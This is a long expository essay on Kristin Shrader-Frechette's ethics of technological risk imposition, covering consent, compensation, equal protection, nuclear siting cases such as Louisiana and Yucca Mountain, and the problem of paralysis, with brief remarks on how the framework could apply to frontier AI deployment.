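# Shrader-Frechette's requirements of consent, compensation and equal protection for technological risk, and whether frontier AI can meet them

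## What does Shrader-Frechette require before a technological risk may be imposed?

Kristin Shrader-Frechette is an American philosopher of science and environmental ethicist. Most of her work concerns risk imposition, which means exposing other people to a chance of harm through one's own activity. For example, a company or government runs a reactor, a waste dump or a chemical plant, and people who did not choose it bear part of the danger. She holds that a society may impose a serious technological risk only if the people who bear it have freely agreed to it knowing the facts, receive compensation, and have the same protection as everyone else. In her view, whoever wants to impose an unequal risk has to justify it. She developed these requirements for nuclear power, toxic waste and pesticides. She did not apply them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time,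 but they can be applied there because deployment (putting a model to use, whether by public release or inside the company that built it) may also endanger people who had no say.

### Reactors, waste and pesticides

Shrader-Frechette trained in mathematics before taking a doctorate in the philosophy of science in 1972, and she taught at the University of Louisville from 1973 to 1982, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Kristin Shrader-Frechette, Biographical Sketch* (2025). In Greenberg and Lowrie's profile *Kristin Shrader-Frechette* (2023), she recalls that farmers came to the university for help while she was there. Their land bordered Maxey Flats, a nuclear-waste site in eastern Kentucky, and they said its managers were pumping radioactive liquid from the burial trenches downhill onto their farms and killing their cows. Geologists had calculated in 1962 that plutonium in the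 ground there would take 24,000 years to move half an inch, but ten years after the site opened, plutonium was found two miles away. If the farmers were right, pumping had moved some of it, and the geologists' forecast had not accounted for what the site's managers would do.

Students from Rubbertown, the chemical district of mostly Black west Louisville, told Shrader-Frechette about their dirty air and their lung and liver problems. Three workers at the B. F. Goodrich plant there had died of the same rare liver cancer. In 1974 the company said these deaths were its first sign that vinyl chloride might be dangerous, but by her account its confidential documents from 1959 already linked the chemical to liver disease. She then did three postdoctoral fellowships, in economics, hydrogeology and biology, so she could check such assessments herself. She later served on the science advisory board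 of the US Environmental Protection Agency and held a chair at Notre Dame from 1998 until 2019.

By the end of the 1980s, disputes over technological risk had become disputes about who was rational. Michigan residents scattered nails and tacks on their roads to stop the state from burying contaminated cattle. New Jersey citizens took officials hostage after the officials had excluded them from a decision about a hazardous-waste facility. American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1974, although the government had forecast a thousand by 2000. Industry spokesmen blamed ignorance and paranoia, and the Department of Energy gave a psychiatrist $85,000 to help counter the public's "irrational fear" of nuclear power. Shrader-Frechette (1991), who describes these episodes in *Risk and Rationality*, grants that ignorance of science was widespread but denies that it explains the protests.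 The National Academy of Sciences had reported that 60 percent of the herbicides used in the United States, by weight, could cause tumours in animals, so people had some reason to fear pesticides.

She also reports that opponents of reactors pointed to the Price-Anderson Act, a law that caps what operators must pay after an accident, and asked why utilities needed the cap if a catastrophe was as improbable as the industry maintained. This argument about probability is weaker than it looks, because a firm can sensibly want protection from a ruinous loss even when the loss is very unlikely. The cap shows only that the industry thought a catastrophe was possible.

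### The three stages of risk assessment

Experts in government and industry commonly divide risk assessment into three stages. With vinyl chloride, for example, they first ask whether the substance threatens health (risk identification). They then estimate how much death or injury each level of exposure causes, and among whom (risk estimation). Last, they judge what level of exposure, if any, society should accept (risk evaluation). Regulators then make sure exposures stay within the accepted level.

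Shrader-Frechette regards the first two stages as largely scientific, but they still call for judgment. Most data on the effects of radiation come from larger doses, so researchers must choose a curve to estimate the effects of small ones. For an exposure of 10 rads, one curve gives 560 extra cancers per million people (excluding leukaemia and multiple myeloma), a second gives 4,732 and a third 10,630. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences saw no reason to prefer any of them at low doses. An assessor who reports a single figure has therefore chosen among estimates that can differ nearly twentyfold.

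Better evidence might narrow disagreements of that kind. At the third stage, however, two people can agree that a plant will kill one neighbour in a hundred thousand each year and still disagree about whether anyone may build it, because one of them cares whether the neighbours consented or who gets the electricity. Shrader-Frechette objects that analysts who use the usual methods assume an answer to this question without discussing it. Risk-cost-benefit analysis converts every risk, cost and benefit into money and adds them up, so analysts who use it in its plain form assume that the size of the total matters more than who bears the costs. The method of revealed preferences treats the levels of risk that people lived with in the past as a guide to what is acceptable now, though past generations may have had those risks forced on them. Even the common definition of risk, the average annual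 probability of death, leaves out injuries, birth defects and the loss of legal rights.

Shrader-Frechette disputed how the third stage, judging whether a risk is acceptable, should be understood. If acceptability is a technical result, the experts who estimate the risk also decide whether it is acceptable, and people living near the plant can be right only if they agree with the experts.

In her interview with Greenberg and Lowrie, Shrader-Frechette says that quantitative methods always deserve support because they clarify complicated problems when people use them well. She objects to their misuse, and lists ways to make a danger look small, such as using samples too small to detect harm, stopping tests too soon, and giving a single estimate where a range is needed.

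### Two opponents and a middle position

She calls her first opponents "naive positivists", chiefly the engineers Chauncey Starr and Christopher Whipple. On her account, they hold that identifying and estimating a hazard involve no value judgments, and that a single rule can then settle whether any hazard is acceptable, such as a rule that risks below a certain probability are insignificant. Views like these underlie a familiar charge against the public. Whipple and Norman Rasmussen, another well-known risk analyst, called people inconsistent if they drove cars but opposed nuclear power, since they accepted a large risk and refused a smaller one. But the charge holds only if nothing except the probability of death may count. People who also care about whether a risk is chosen, or whether it falls on those who benefit, can consistently drive and oppose nuclear power.

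The probabilities were not always sound either. Roger Cooke, a risk analyst who worked with Shrader-Frechette, checked a classic 1975 study of reactor risk against the record of seven kinds of event that can start a core melt. By her account in Greenberg and Lowrie, all seven observed frequencies fell outside the study's 90 percent confidence bands. If the bands were accurate, the expected number outside them would be less than one.

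Shrader-Frechette argues more generally that nobody can do science without value judgments. Using a classification from the philosopher Helen Longino, she separates bias (bending or omitting data to suit oneself), which researchers can and should keep out, from the choices of method that every researcher has to make, such as which data to collect and how to interpret them. A positivist could accept this and reply that experts are still the best people to choose the method. This reply is somewhat convincing for the first two stages but much less so for the third, where the choice is about what some people may do to others. Training in engineering gives no special authority over that choice.

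The leading figures in the other camp, her "cultural relativists", are the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who wrote *Risk and Culture* together. They thought that a society picks the dangers it worries about according to how it is organised. In one of the camp's examples, the Lele of Zaire faced a high risk of leprosy and ulcers but chose to focus on lightning, just as Americans overlook sunburn and house fires and focus on pesticides. On this view, risk is a collective construct, and no one can call one judgment of it better than another.

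Shrader-Frechette replies that Douglas and Wildavsky are inconsistent. They treat American environmentalists as superstitious about purity, and they admit to a bias of their own toward the "center", meaning markets and established institutions. If no judgment is better than another, they have no grounds for either attitude. She adds that explaining where a belief came from does not show that it is false. Both points seem right. Her argument from insurance is weaker. She says insurance companies would go out of business if all evaluations of risk were equally good, but insurers estimate how often houses burn down, not whether anyone may put a neighbour's house at risk. Their success shows that some estimates are better than others, which a relativist about acceptability could accept.

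Shrader-Frechette's argument about practical consequences is stronger. If every evaluation were as good as every other, a company could avoid paying for pollution controls by citing its own evaluation, and regulators would have no grounds to object. Both labels are hers. Douglas and Wildavsky wrote of their own theory that "there is nothing relativistic in this exercise", a denial she quotes and rejects.

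Her own position, "scientific proceduralism", lies between the two. She argues that an evaluation of risk can be objective even though none is free of values, because by objectivity she means even-handedness, not infallibility. An objective evaluation must pass two tests. It must explain and predict well, so it has to change if, for example, accidents prove more frequent than it predicted. It must also stand up to criticism and amendment by scientists and by the laypeople whom the hazard is likely to affect. The second test makes the position political, since it gives the neighbours of a plant a part in deciding whether the evaluation is reasonable. But debate can go on forever, and the two tests don't settle what should happen when the engineers and the neighbours have heard each other out and still disagree.

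### The requirements

Four of Shrader-Frechette's requirements for imposing a technological risk matter here. People must give free informed consent before anyone exposes them to a serious hazard, which means they must be competent, have the relevant facts, understand them and agree without coercion. Those who impose a risk must compensate the people who bear it, both for unavoidable risks and for any harm that follows. Everyone is entitled to equal protection, so no group may carry more of the danger merely because it is poor, distant or badly organised. Finally, anyone who wants to impose a risk unequally bears the burden of proof and may not do so without justifying it.

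Shrader-Frechette developed these requirements over several books, beginning with *Nuclear Power and Public Policy* (1980), a study of the social and ethical problems of fission. In *Risk and Rationality*, she took the consent requirement from medical ethics and combined it with legal rights to due process and compensation. She also argued there that, when the facts are uncertain, it is more important for society to avoid using an unsafe technology than to avoid rejecting a safe one. In *Burying Uncertainty* (1993), she argued against permanently storing nuclear waste underground, as the US government was planning to do at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. She had come across several springs on walks in the area, which the plan's proponents said would stay dry for millennia.

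Shrader-Frechette treats equal protection most fully in *Environmental Justice* (2002), where she calls it the principle of prima facie political equality. Under this principle, only unequal treatment needs a defence. The philosopher Katie McShane complains in a review that the book never states the principle clearly, though she finds its use in the cases clear enough. Most of the violations are failures to get informed consent or to compensate.

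One of those cases was a uranium enrichment plant that a consortium wanted to build beside a poor African American community in Louisiana. McShane reports that residents lacked accurate information about the plant's risks, that the selection process left out some of the communities most likely to feel the plant's effects, and that those who did take part were deciding in severe poverty. This time the consortium did not build the plant. Shrader-Frechette said in Notre Dame Magazine's *Environmental Protection Agent* that her part was to show that the science in the environmental impact statement was faulty and its cost-benefit analysis wrong. In her work, the moral requirements go together with checking such analyses, because nobody can consent to a risk based on a false estimate.

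A prima facie right is one that holds unless someone shows a stronger moral reason against it. Shrader-Frechette (2007), in *Human Rights and Duties to Alleviate Environmental Injustice*, argues that anyone who challenges such a right therefore bears the burden of proof. Her requirements are thus not absolute bans. A defender of an unequal arrangement can justify it by showing any one of three things: that the inequality arose from natural causes and not from injustice; that its victims receive adequate compensation for the threats to their rights to life, to know and to consent; or that no workable alternative would improve matters.

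The second defence is hard to reconcile with the consent requirement. It appears to let adequate compensation excuse an arrangement that threatened people's right to consent, whereas *Risk and Rationality* requires both consent before the risk begins and compensation. Perhaps Shrader-Frechette would say that compensation for a threat to life is almost never adequate. Otherwise, a rich enough imposer could avoid the need for consent by paying compensation.

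Shrader-Frechette did not write these requirements with AI in mind. The list of publications in the University of Notre Dame sketch, dated 1 February 2025, has no title on artificial intelligence. The closest are papers from the 1970s on cybernetics and on information-theoretic accounts of the mind, and a much later chapter on how people use computer models to misdescribe uncertainty about serious threats. She did apply her approach to other new technologies, as in a 2007 paper on the toxicology of nanomaterials and what to assume when their effects are uncertain.

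*Risk and Rationality* concerns risks that society imposes, and Shrader-Frechette sets aside those that people choose and can avoid, such as diet drinks and oral contraceptives. Applied to AI, that limit would exclude much of what a person risks by opening a chatbot and relying on its answers. It would include the risk of being defrauded by someone using a model that the victim has never used. It would also include deployment inside a company, since people outside may bear a risk from a model that they cannot avoid and may not know exists.

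## What makes consent to a technological risk free and informed?

The idea of free informed consent comes from medicine. Accounts given at the Nuremberg trials of Nazi experiments on prisoners led people to ask what counts as agreeing to an experiment. The term "informed consent" appeared about ten years later, when American malpractice cases brought the matter to doctors' attention, and philosophers began to analyse it seriously around 1972. Nearly all of their work concerned patients and research subjects, but Shrader-Frechette extended it to people who live or work near a hazard.

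She takes four conditions from this literature. Disclosure requires whoever seeks consent to share the relevant facts, including those that the people at risk consider relevant. Nobody can list every effect of a new plant, but whoever seeks consent must at least share everything they know that bears on the decision, especially the uncertainties. Understanding requires more than documents, and professionals have a duty to help, for example by comparing the risk with familiar ones. Voluntariness means freedom from coercion, which rules out threats, manipulation and, in her view, offers that a needy person has no real choice but to accept, such as early parole for a prisoner who joins a medical experiment. Competence is the ability to make the decision on rational grounds.

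American rules allow radiation workers much higher doses than the public, and most scientists think that the effects of radiation add up over time with no safe threshold. Shrader-Frechette (2007) therefore argues in *Trimming Exposure Data, Putting Radiation Workers at Risk* that workers need to know their cumulative doses before they can consent to further exposure, and she proposes a national registry to record those doses. According to McShane's account of the cases in *Environmental Justice*, managers at some Department of Energy plants did not tell workers how much radiation they had received.

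### From the clinic to the reactor

Shrader-Frechette applies these conditions outside medicine because she holds that, in any field, nobody has the right to impose an avoidable and serious risk on another person without that person's consent. In *Perceived Risks Versus Actual Risks*, Shrader-Frechette (1990) compares the engineer to a doctor. A doctor usually knows more than the patient about a procedure, and the patient may be quite wrong about its dangers, but the patient still decides. Similarly, an engineer who knows more than the neighbours about a reactor has no right to decide for them. If this is correct, the charge that the public exaggerates nuclear risks does little to justify imposing them, because people can be mistaken about a risk and still be entitled to refuse it.

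Most medical treatment is meant to help the patient, while the benefits of a reactor or waste dump go largely to people who live elsewhere. The neighbours are more like healthy volunteers in an experiment, whose consent matters all the more because they gain little. The comparison with medicine is weaker when someone refuses, because one patient's refusal leaves the next patient free to choose differently, whereas the neighbours of a reactor all live with it or none of them do. One neighbour's refusal therefore either stops the project or has no effect. The four conditions define consent for an individual and include no rule for combining the answers of a whole town, because medicine did not need one.

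### When acceptance is not consent

In *Burying Uncertainty*, Shrader-Frechette calls it the "consent inference" when assessors mistakenly evaluate a hazard without considering whether the people at risk have really consented. Her main example is paid work. According to the economic theory of the compensating wage differential, riskier jobs pay more, other things being equal, and the extra pay compensates workers for the danger. A worker who accepts the wage has apparently agreed to the risk.

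Shrader-Frechette cites sociological findings that people become less willing to take risky jobs or tolerate hazardous facilities nearby as their education and income rise. The people best able to consent, because they understand long-term risks and can afford to say no, therefore tend to refuse, and those who accept are often poor or have little schooling. She concludes that assessors should judge a hazard less acceptable when the people exposed to it are less likely to have genuinely consented.

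Shrader-Frechette overstates her case when she writes that people who are able to consent will very likely never do so. Test pilots and radiologists take risks that they understand very well. A poor worker may also understand a risk perfectly and accept it because the alternatives are worse, and the sociological findings can't separate that worker from one who is unaware of the danger. The findings do suggest that willingness depends on a person's alternatives. An official who finds that a poor town is willing to host a dump has learned something about the town's poverty but rather little about whether the dump is acceptable. It would be more informative to know whether the residents would still accept the dump if they had a similar offer without the hazard.

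### The uranium plant in Louisiana

The proposed enrichment plant in Louisiana, which Shrader-Frechette discusses in *Environmental Justice*, can be used to test all four conditions. A consortium called Louisiana Energy Services wanted to build it on 442 acres about five miles from the town of Homer. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Louisiana Energy Services, L.P* (1997), the decision of the three judges who heard the case for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the area. The site lay between two settlements, Forest Grove and Center Springs, which together had about 250 residents, 97 percent of them African American. Freed slaves had founded Forest Grove at the end of the Civil War, and many residents descended from the first settlers. Some residents had no drinkable supply and had to carry water home. The consortium planned to close or move the road that joined the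 two settlements, whose churches shared a minister.

McShane reports that residents lacked accurate information about the risks, as well as important information about the company's criteria for choosing a site, the nature of the plant and the alternatives. The government's analysis was also incomplete. Wigley and Shrader-Frechette (1994), in *Comments on the Draft Environmental Impact Statement*, objected that NRC staff had judged the danger insignificant without a probabilistic risk assessment, the usual method of estimating how likely each kind of accident is. The staff said that the largest release into the air could come from the rupture, at the feed stage, of an autoclave, a heated vessel for the uranium compound. They had not analysed autoclave rupture in detail, and gave as one reason that no such failure had occurred in 32 years of experience with enrichment plants.

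Wigley and Shrader-Frechette reply that a clean record of 32 years is consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 10 or 20 years. If failures happened once in 20 years on average, there would be about a 19 percent chance of seeing none in 32 years, so that rate is plausible. At one in 10 years the chance falls to about 3 percent, so the record is evidence against a rate that high. But the objection about disclosure holds at either rate, because nobody had worked out how likely the worst accident was, and so nobody could tell the neighbours.

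As evidence that residents lacked the understanding consent requires, Wigley and Shrader-Frechette cite a high-school dropout rate of 47 percent in the parish (the Louisiana equivalent of a county). This is the weakest part of their case. A parish-wide rate can't show that any particular resident failed to understand the plant, and local opponents formed a group, found lawyers and experts, and fought the application for years. Shrader-Frechette can argue that poor schooling doesn't also rule out refusal, because refusal needn't be informed, just as a patient with mistaken ideas about an operation may still decline it. The uncomfortable result is that poor communities with little schooling could turn down a hazardous plant but never validly accept one, whatever they thought of the bargain. Giving them independent advice and more time would respect them better than ruling that their agreement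 doesn't count.

Wigley and Shrader-Frechette doubt that consent was voluntary because the residents were poor and the jobs on offer paid well. Per capita earnings in the parish were about $5,800 a year, and the draft statement promised jobs that paid $37,000 on average. This comparison exaggerates the temptation, because the per capita figure includes children and others without jobs. The draft statement put average earnings at about half the pay of the new jobs. A job at double the usual pay is still attractive where unemployment is high, but Wigley and Shrader-Frechette also say that few of the jobs would have gone to the poorest residents. If so, many of those people faced no irresistible offer. They would have lived near the plant and gained little from it, which is a failure of fairness more than of voluntariness. Wigley and Shrader-Frechette do not claim that the residents lacked competence.

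A more basic problem was that the company looked for agreement in the wrong place. *Analysis of Racially Disparate Impacts in the Siting of Environmental Hazards* (Henderson, Bailey and Mendy, 1996) reports that its criteria for a site included "local support" and "opinion leader unity", and that it applied them to Homer, a mostly white town, and not to the two settlements beside the site. Turner's *Homer, Louisiana* describes a party at the Homer courthouse in June 1989 where a US senator gave a speech and the company paid for the food. Support of that kind in Homer is not evidence of consent in Forest Grove.

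Most of these accounts come from one side. Henderson and colleagues worked for the legal organisation that helped to develop the opponents' discrimination claims, and Turner's piece was published by Earthjustice, the later name of the group whose lawyer represented the opponents. Shrader-Frechette was not neutral either. The opponents' group, Citizens Against Nuclear Trash (CANT 1994), listed her among the experts who had helped with its comments on the draft statement. But the judges found no serious dispute about where the site was or who lived around it.

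The judges refused the licence in May 1997, and the NRC (1997) announced that the company could amend its application and try again. The judges had found that the staff's final statement dealt inadequately with the effects of moving the road and with the plant's effect on local property values. They also wanted a thorough investigation into whether racial discrimination had influenced the choice of site. On appeal, the NRC (1998) upheld the findings on the road and property values but removed the requirement for an investigation. *Staff Requirements* (Hoyle, 1998) records that the case ended on 30 April 1998, when the commissioners let the company withdraw its application. In the same order they repeated that the president's 1994 executive order on environmental justice had created no new rights or remedies.

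So the residents kept the plant out, but no one ruled that it needed their consent. They won because of defects in the paperwork, which a company can correct. The consortium next tried Tennessee, where citizens and community leaders did not believe its promises about radioactive waste, according to NIRS's *Louisiana Energy Services (LES)*, a page by an anti-nuclear campaign group. In December 2003 it applied again, for a site in New Mexico, where it opened a plant in 2010.

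### Yucca Mountain and people not yet born

The Department of Energy planned to bury spent reactor fuel permanently at Yucca Mountain, in Nevada. The standards of the time required the canisters to contain the waste almost completely for at least 300 years, and scientists expected that for at least 1,000 years none of it would reach places where people could come into contact with it. The people most at risk would therefore be born long after everyone who had used the electricity had died.

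Shrader-Frechette argues that the plan failed the conditions even for people living in Nevada at the time. The department's assessors generally left out scenarios with less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening during the period under study. The department refused to pay for independent experts to examine the site until the state's attorney general sued. Auditors at the General Accounting Office concluded that the department had not let states and tribes take part as fully as Congress intended. In 1991, newspapers obtained a confidential letter about a $9 million advertising campaign by nuclear utilities to overcome Nevada's resistance. The utilities expected to charge their customers for the campaign. She calls it strong evidence of coercion, but coercion seems the wrong word for advertisements, which people can ignore. Her other description, manipulation, fits better because the opponents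 had no comparable budget for a reply.

The federal offer of money put more direct pressure on the state. Nevada could receive millions of dollars a year if it gave up its right to veto the repository, and otherwise it had to pay for its own scientific studies and lawsuits. About 80 percent of Nevadans still opposed the site. Congress overrode the state's formal objection in 2002, and the Obama administration later stopped the project.

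Future people cannot consent, so defenders of burying the waste may say that the present generation consents on their behalf, as a parent does for a child. Shrader-Frechette replies that the people who favour burial are a minority once one counts everyone who will ever live with the waste, and that even now most people don't believe burial is safe. Following John Rawls, she adds that people have reason to put up with a majority's unjust decisions only if the burdens of injustice fall more or less evenly over time, and this burden falls mainly on later generations.

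The first reply would also count against digging a canal or founding a city, because the living are outnumbered in every decision with distant effects. Her appeal to Rawls is better because it explains what is wrong with this decision in particular, which is that one group takes most of the benefit and leaves most of the danger to another. It still faces a difficulty, because the waste already exists and someone born in 2090 will have consented to neither a repository nor a storage yard that needs guards.

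She proposes instead keeping the waste above ground in monitored, retrievable storage for about a hundred years, and then deciding whether to bury it. She grants that buried waste is safer from terrorists and human error, though more likely to leak unseen. She claims only that monitoring would give later generations more information and more opportunity to exercise consent, not that storage would secure their consent. This seems the most the argument can support. Nobody can get permission from the unborn, but a decision they can reverse leaves them some of the control that consent is supposed to protect. Anyone who doubts that governments will look after the storage sites for a century may still prefer burial.

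### Negotiation as a way to get consent

Living people can speak for themselves, and in *Risk and Rationality* Shrader-Frechette proposes that they negotiate with those who want to impose the risk. She was dissatisfied with the usual American procedure, in which members of the public could apply to "intervene" before an agency such as the NRC. People had trouble becoming intervenors, and those who did had no guarantee of funds. They could ask whether a reactor would meet the radiation standards but could not challenge the standards themselves, and often the agency had in effect already decided.

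Shrader-Frechette sets three conditions for a fair negotiation. The parties should have roughly equal political and economic power, so taxpayers should pay for the citizens' experts, lawyers and staff. The government should also fund rival risk assessments that start from different values and use different methods. Finally, a group of citizens and experts without conflicts of interest should run the process instead of a regulatory agency. These conditions would remedy much of what went wrong in Louisiana and Nevada. Residents with their own experts could find out what a company had left out and get help understanding it, and with equal funds they could hold out longer.

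Shrader-Frechette also draws a practical argument from a long dispute over a power project on the Hudson River. The US Environmental Protection Agency and five New York utilities spent tens of millions of dollars and more than a decade studying the effects on striped bass, but biologists still could not predict the long-term effects. The parties ended the dispute by agreeing on measures to limit the harm, which shows that people can settle a conflict while the science remains unresolved. Citizens' and environmental groups also joined the settlement, but the case provides little evidence about consent to personal danger because the dispute was over harm to fish.

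Evidence nearer to her purpose comes from Elizabeth Peelle, a sociologist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Peelle studied three plans that utilities had negotiated with local people, for nuclear plants in Tennessee and Washington State and a coal plant in Wyoming. The utilities had met resistance, including a county's refusal to rezone a site and a legal challenge from the Sierra Club and the Farm Bureau. Each plan cost the utility between $125,000 and $900,000 a year, provided to the community as advances on future taxes or as grants and loan guarantees. All three plans included some monitoring of hazards. The Wyoming plan was the most comprehensive and guaranteed money for mental health and social services, recreation, roads and police.

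Peelle studied citizens' task forces and forums on nuclear and toxic waste in several states and concluded that people who take part in a decision are more likely to accept it. Shrader-Frechette reports that the plans reduced delays and uncertainty about whether a plant could go ahead. But Peelle chose cases that had succeeded, and both she and Shrader-Frechette counted participation as successful if the informed, affected public found the decision acceptable. Such cases can show what successful negotiations have in common, but not how often negotiation succeeds. Shrader-Frechette admits that opponents may see negotiation as a way to co-opt them and that developers may see it as an expensive way to buy agreement.

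### Whether a community can consent for its members

Representatives agree to a negotiated plan, and some residents will have opposed it. Unlike the patient in the medical comparison, who authorises a risk to her own body, a task force authorises a risk to other people's. Shrader-Frechette leaves open who the negotiators should be and how to choose them, saying that policymakers, arbitrators and sociologists are better placed to decide. That is a serious omission, because in Louisiana almost everything depended on whether the company asked Homer or Forest Grove.

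Her use of Rawls suggests part of an answer. Citizens have reason to accept a majority's decision when burdens even out over time, so that those who lose one vote gain from another. But a hazardous plant concentrates its danger on the nearest households for decades. If the whole county votes, a majority could accept a danger that falls mainly on others, as in the decisions she criticises at Yucca Mountain. Community acceptance comes closer to consent when the voters are the people most at risk and those who disagree can afford to leave. Even then, it isn't consent by each member. Requiring everyone's consent would let one resident stop any project, and the most a vote can offer is a fair procedure in which the losers had a real say.

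The Tennessee task force, which considered a Department of Energy proposal for a temporary nuclear waste store, ran into the opposite problem. Shrader-Frechette reports that local opinion went from mostly negative to mostly positive after the group began work. But state leaders and people further from the site still opposed the store, and Congress cancelled the plan in 1987.

Governments have since tried to make local willingness part of the procedure, an approach called consent-based siting. In 2023 the US Department of Energy gave $26 million to 13 groups to discuss with communities how the process should work, but did not yet ask anyone to host waste. Local willingness is still a policy there, not a legal right. In 2025 the Supreme Court rejected Texas's challenge to a federal licence for a private waste store inside the state because Texas had not been a party to the licensing proceeding.

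Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the nuclear utilities fund, invited communities to volunteer from 2010 and chose a site in north-western Ontario in November 2024. Both official hosts had agreed by then. In the township of Ignace, about 77 percent of those who voted were in favour, and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation voted to let detailed studies go ahead. This process met more of Shrader-Frechette's conditions than the Louisiana or Nevada cases did, since the communities had years to learn about the plan and could withdraw. But Ignace stood to receive substantial payments, so her worry about attractive offers to struggling towns still applies. The site is also about 40 kilometres from Ignace. Within weeks of the decision, another First Nation, Eagle Lake, went to court, arguing that the land was part of its territory and that the organisation had wrongly refused to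 treat it as a host.

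## Would a consent requirement forbid almost everything?

The Canadian communities could refuse one project at one known site, but people impose most risks on each other without asking. Drivers endanger every pedestrian they pass, an airliner can crash onto people who have never flown, and smoke from a coal plant drifts over towns that buy their electricity elsewhere. If nobody may impose a risk without the consent of everyone who bears it, any one of these people can stop the driver, the airline or the plant. Almost everything people do carries a small risk to someone else, so the requirement seems to forbid almost everything. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

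Requiring unanimous consent would almost certainly block even a very popular project. Suppose a plant would endanger a town of 10,000 people, each of whom has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing it. On average, ten people would refuse. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.00005. Each resident's chance of refusing would have to be below about 1 in 14,000 for unanimity to be as likely as not. Real neighbours influence each other, so unanimity is somewhat likelier than this calculation suggests. But a veto also gives people a reason to refuse projects they don't mind, because the last person to sign can demand a large payment.

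The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that the medical idea of informed consent doesn't transfer to engineering. In *Informed Consent Out of Context*, which cites Shrader-Frechette's work on nuclear waste, Hansson (2006) objects that a doctor knows who the patient is, while nobody can list everyone an engineering project affects, and that giving each of them a veto would be unrealistic. He also objects that consent only lets people accept or reject an option somebody else has already chosen, when the public should help work out the options. Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, also counts scale among the most prominent differences between medicine and technology.

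One way out is to drop individual consent and ask only whether the total benefits exceed the total harms. But as the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* points out, a utilitarian who reasons this way draws no moral distinction between taking a serious risk to gain some advantage and imposing the same risk on someone else for the same purpose. Most philosophers who have written on paralysis have therefore looked for a position between giving everyone a veto and adding up benefits and harms.

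### A risk too small to matter

Robert Nozick raised the difficulty for his own theory of rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of the minimal state. He asked how small a chance of killing people violates their rights, given that killing them does. A threshold probability, below which a risk violates no rights, is hard to justify in his tradition, which sets no such threshold for harm. Stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so a defender of the threshold would have to explain why a tiny chance of death does not. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk imposition unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies.

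Regulators often treat a risk as negligible, or "de minimis", if it adds less than one in a million to a person's yearly chance of dying, which is roughly the death rate from natural hazards. Shrader-Frechette denies that any such level is harmless. She borrows a story from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which a hundred bandits each steal a different villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the hundred villagers' bowls. No bandit does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers go just as hungry.

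Small risks add up in the same way. A person exposed to a thousand sources of danger, each with a one-in-a-million chance of killing them in a given year, has about a 7 percent chance of dying from one of them over 70 years. In a country of 300 million people, a single source at that level would kill about 300 people a year. An average risk can also understate the danger to some people, because one person can be two hundred times as sensitive to a chemical as another. A level that is negligible for most adults may be dangerous for a child or someone who is already ill.

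Very small risk estimates also deserve distrust because the calculations behind them may be wrong. Hansson (2004) suggests in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that, for people who are not experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the main part of the risk. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their model is badly wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of error. Shrader-Frechette makes the same point with cards. The odds of a royal flush in an honest deal are about 1 in 650,000 (she gives 1 in 464,000), but anyone who sees one should also consider cheating, which she thinks could be as common as 1 in 10,000.

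Her best-known example is less successful. A standard estimate put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year. She asks whether it would be irrational to refuse a game of Russian roulette at those odds, and answers that any probability of death may be too high if the benefits are too small. This is true, but a reactor produces electricity, whereas the player gains nothing from the game. Also, 1 in 17,000 is the player's chance of death, but for the reactor it is the chance of a core melt, which most neighbours would probably survive. The example does show that size alone cannot settle whether a risk is acceptable, because a person may reasonably refuse a small risk that serves no purpose.

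The argument from accumulation shows that a limit on each source of danger is inadequate, but it doesn't rule out a limit on the total danger any one person may bear, which is what the villagers needed. Shrader-Frechette calls the matter a dilemma, since regulators need some figure to set pollution controls and nobody can reduce risk to zero. She doesn't reject limits, but she denies that a risk is acceptable just because it falls below one.

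This makes paralysis harder to avoid, because she cannot exempt everyday activities just because their risks are improbable. Smith observes in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy* that a right against every imposition of risk would make it wrong to use a toaster. McCarthy accepts in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* that only some risks need consent. Any defender of consent then has to say what distinguishes those risks, without relying on probability alone.

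### Paying instead of asking

Nozick considered three ways to treat an action that might violate someone's rights. Society could prohibit it, permit it if the agent compensates those who are actually harmed, or permit it if the agent compensates everyone who was put at risk. He thought prohibiting all risky actions would fit badly with a free society, but he did not want to permit all of them in exchange for compensation either. If people could assault one another and pay their victims afterwards, everyone would live in fear, and those who were never attacked would receive nothing for having been afraid. He therefore allowed society to prohibit some risky actions. Those who benefit from such a prohibition must compensate the people it seriously disadvantages, such as a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive.

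Requiring compensation instead of consent removes the veto, so a driver can set off without asking anyone. But whoever assesses the damage then sets the price, whereas a person who can refuse can also bargain. Nozick saw that if the agent need only leave the victim no worse off, the agent keeps all the gain from the transaction. Compensation after the event also does little for someone who has died, so his approach suits minor damage, such as a dented car, better than a reactor accident.

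In "Imposing Risks" (1985), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines turning on her stove and, through a freak accident, causing her neighbour's death. She holds that she ought not to have caused the death but that turning on the stove was permissible. If she is right, people can have a claim against being killed without having a claim against every act that might kill them, so the right to life does not forbid almost everything. Critics reply that her two judgments conflict, because in this case she caused the death by turning on the stove.

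Even if they do conflict, the case supports a more modest point about reciprocal risk. Nobody thinks Thomson should have asked her neighbour before making coffee, partly because the neighbour's stove puts Thomson at risk too. The residents of Forest Grove did not put the enrichment company's shareholders at any similar risk.

### Agreement that nobody gave

If officials cannot ask everyone, they may be able to rely on a substitute for explicit consent. Douglas MacLean's "Risk and Consent" (1982) considers such substitutes for decisions that a central authority makes for a whole population. They include agreement inferred from how people behave in markets and agreement that people would give if they were rational. Both are easier to obtain than explicit consent, but they justify less. The wage premium for dangerous work, which Shrader-Frechette criticises, is an example of the first kind.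 An authority that relies on the second kind is defending its own decision, because the people affected have not made one.

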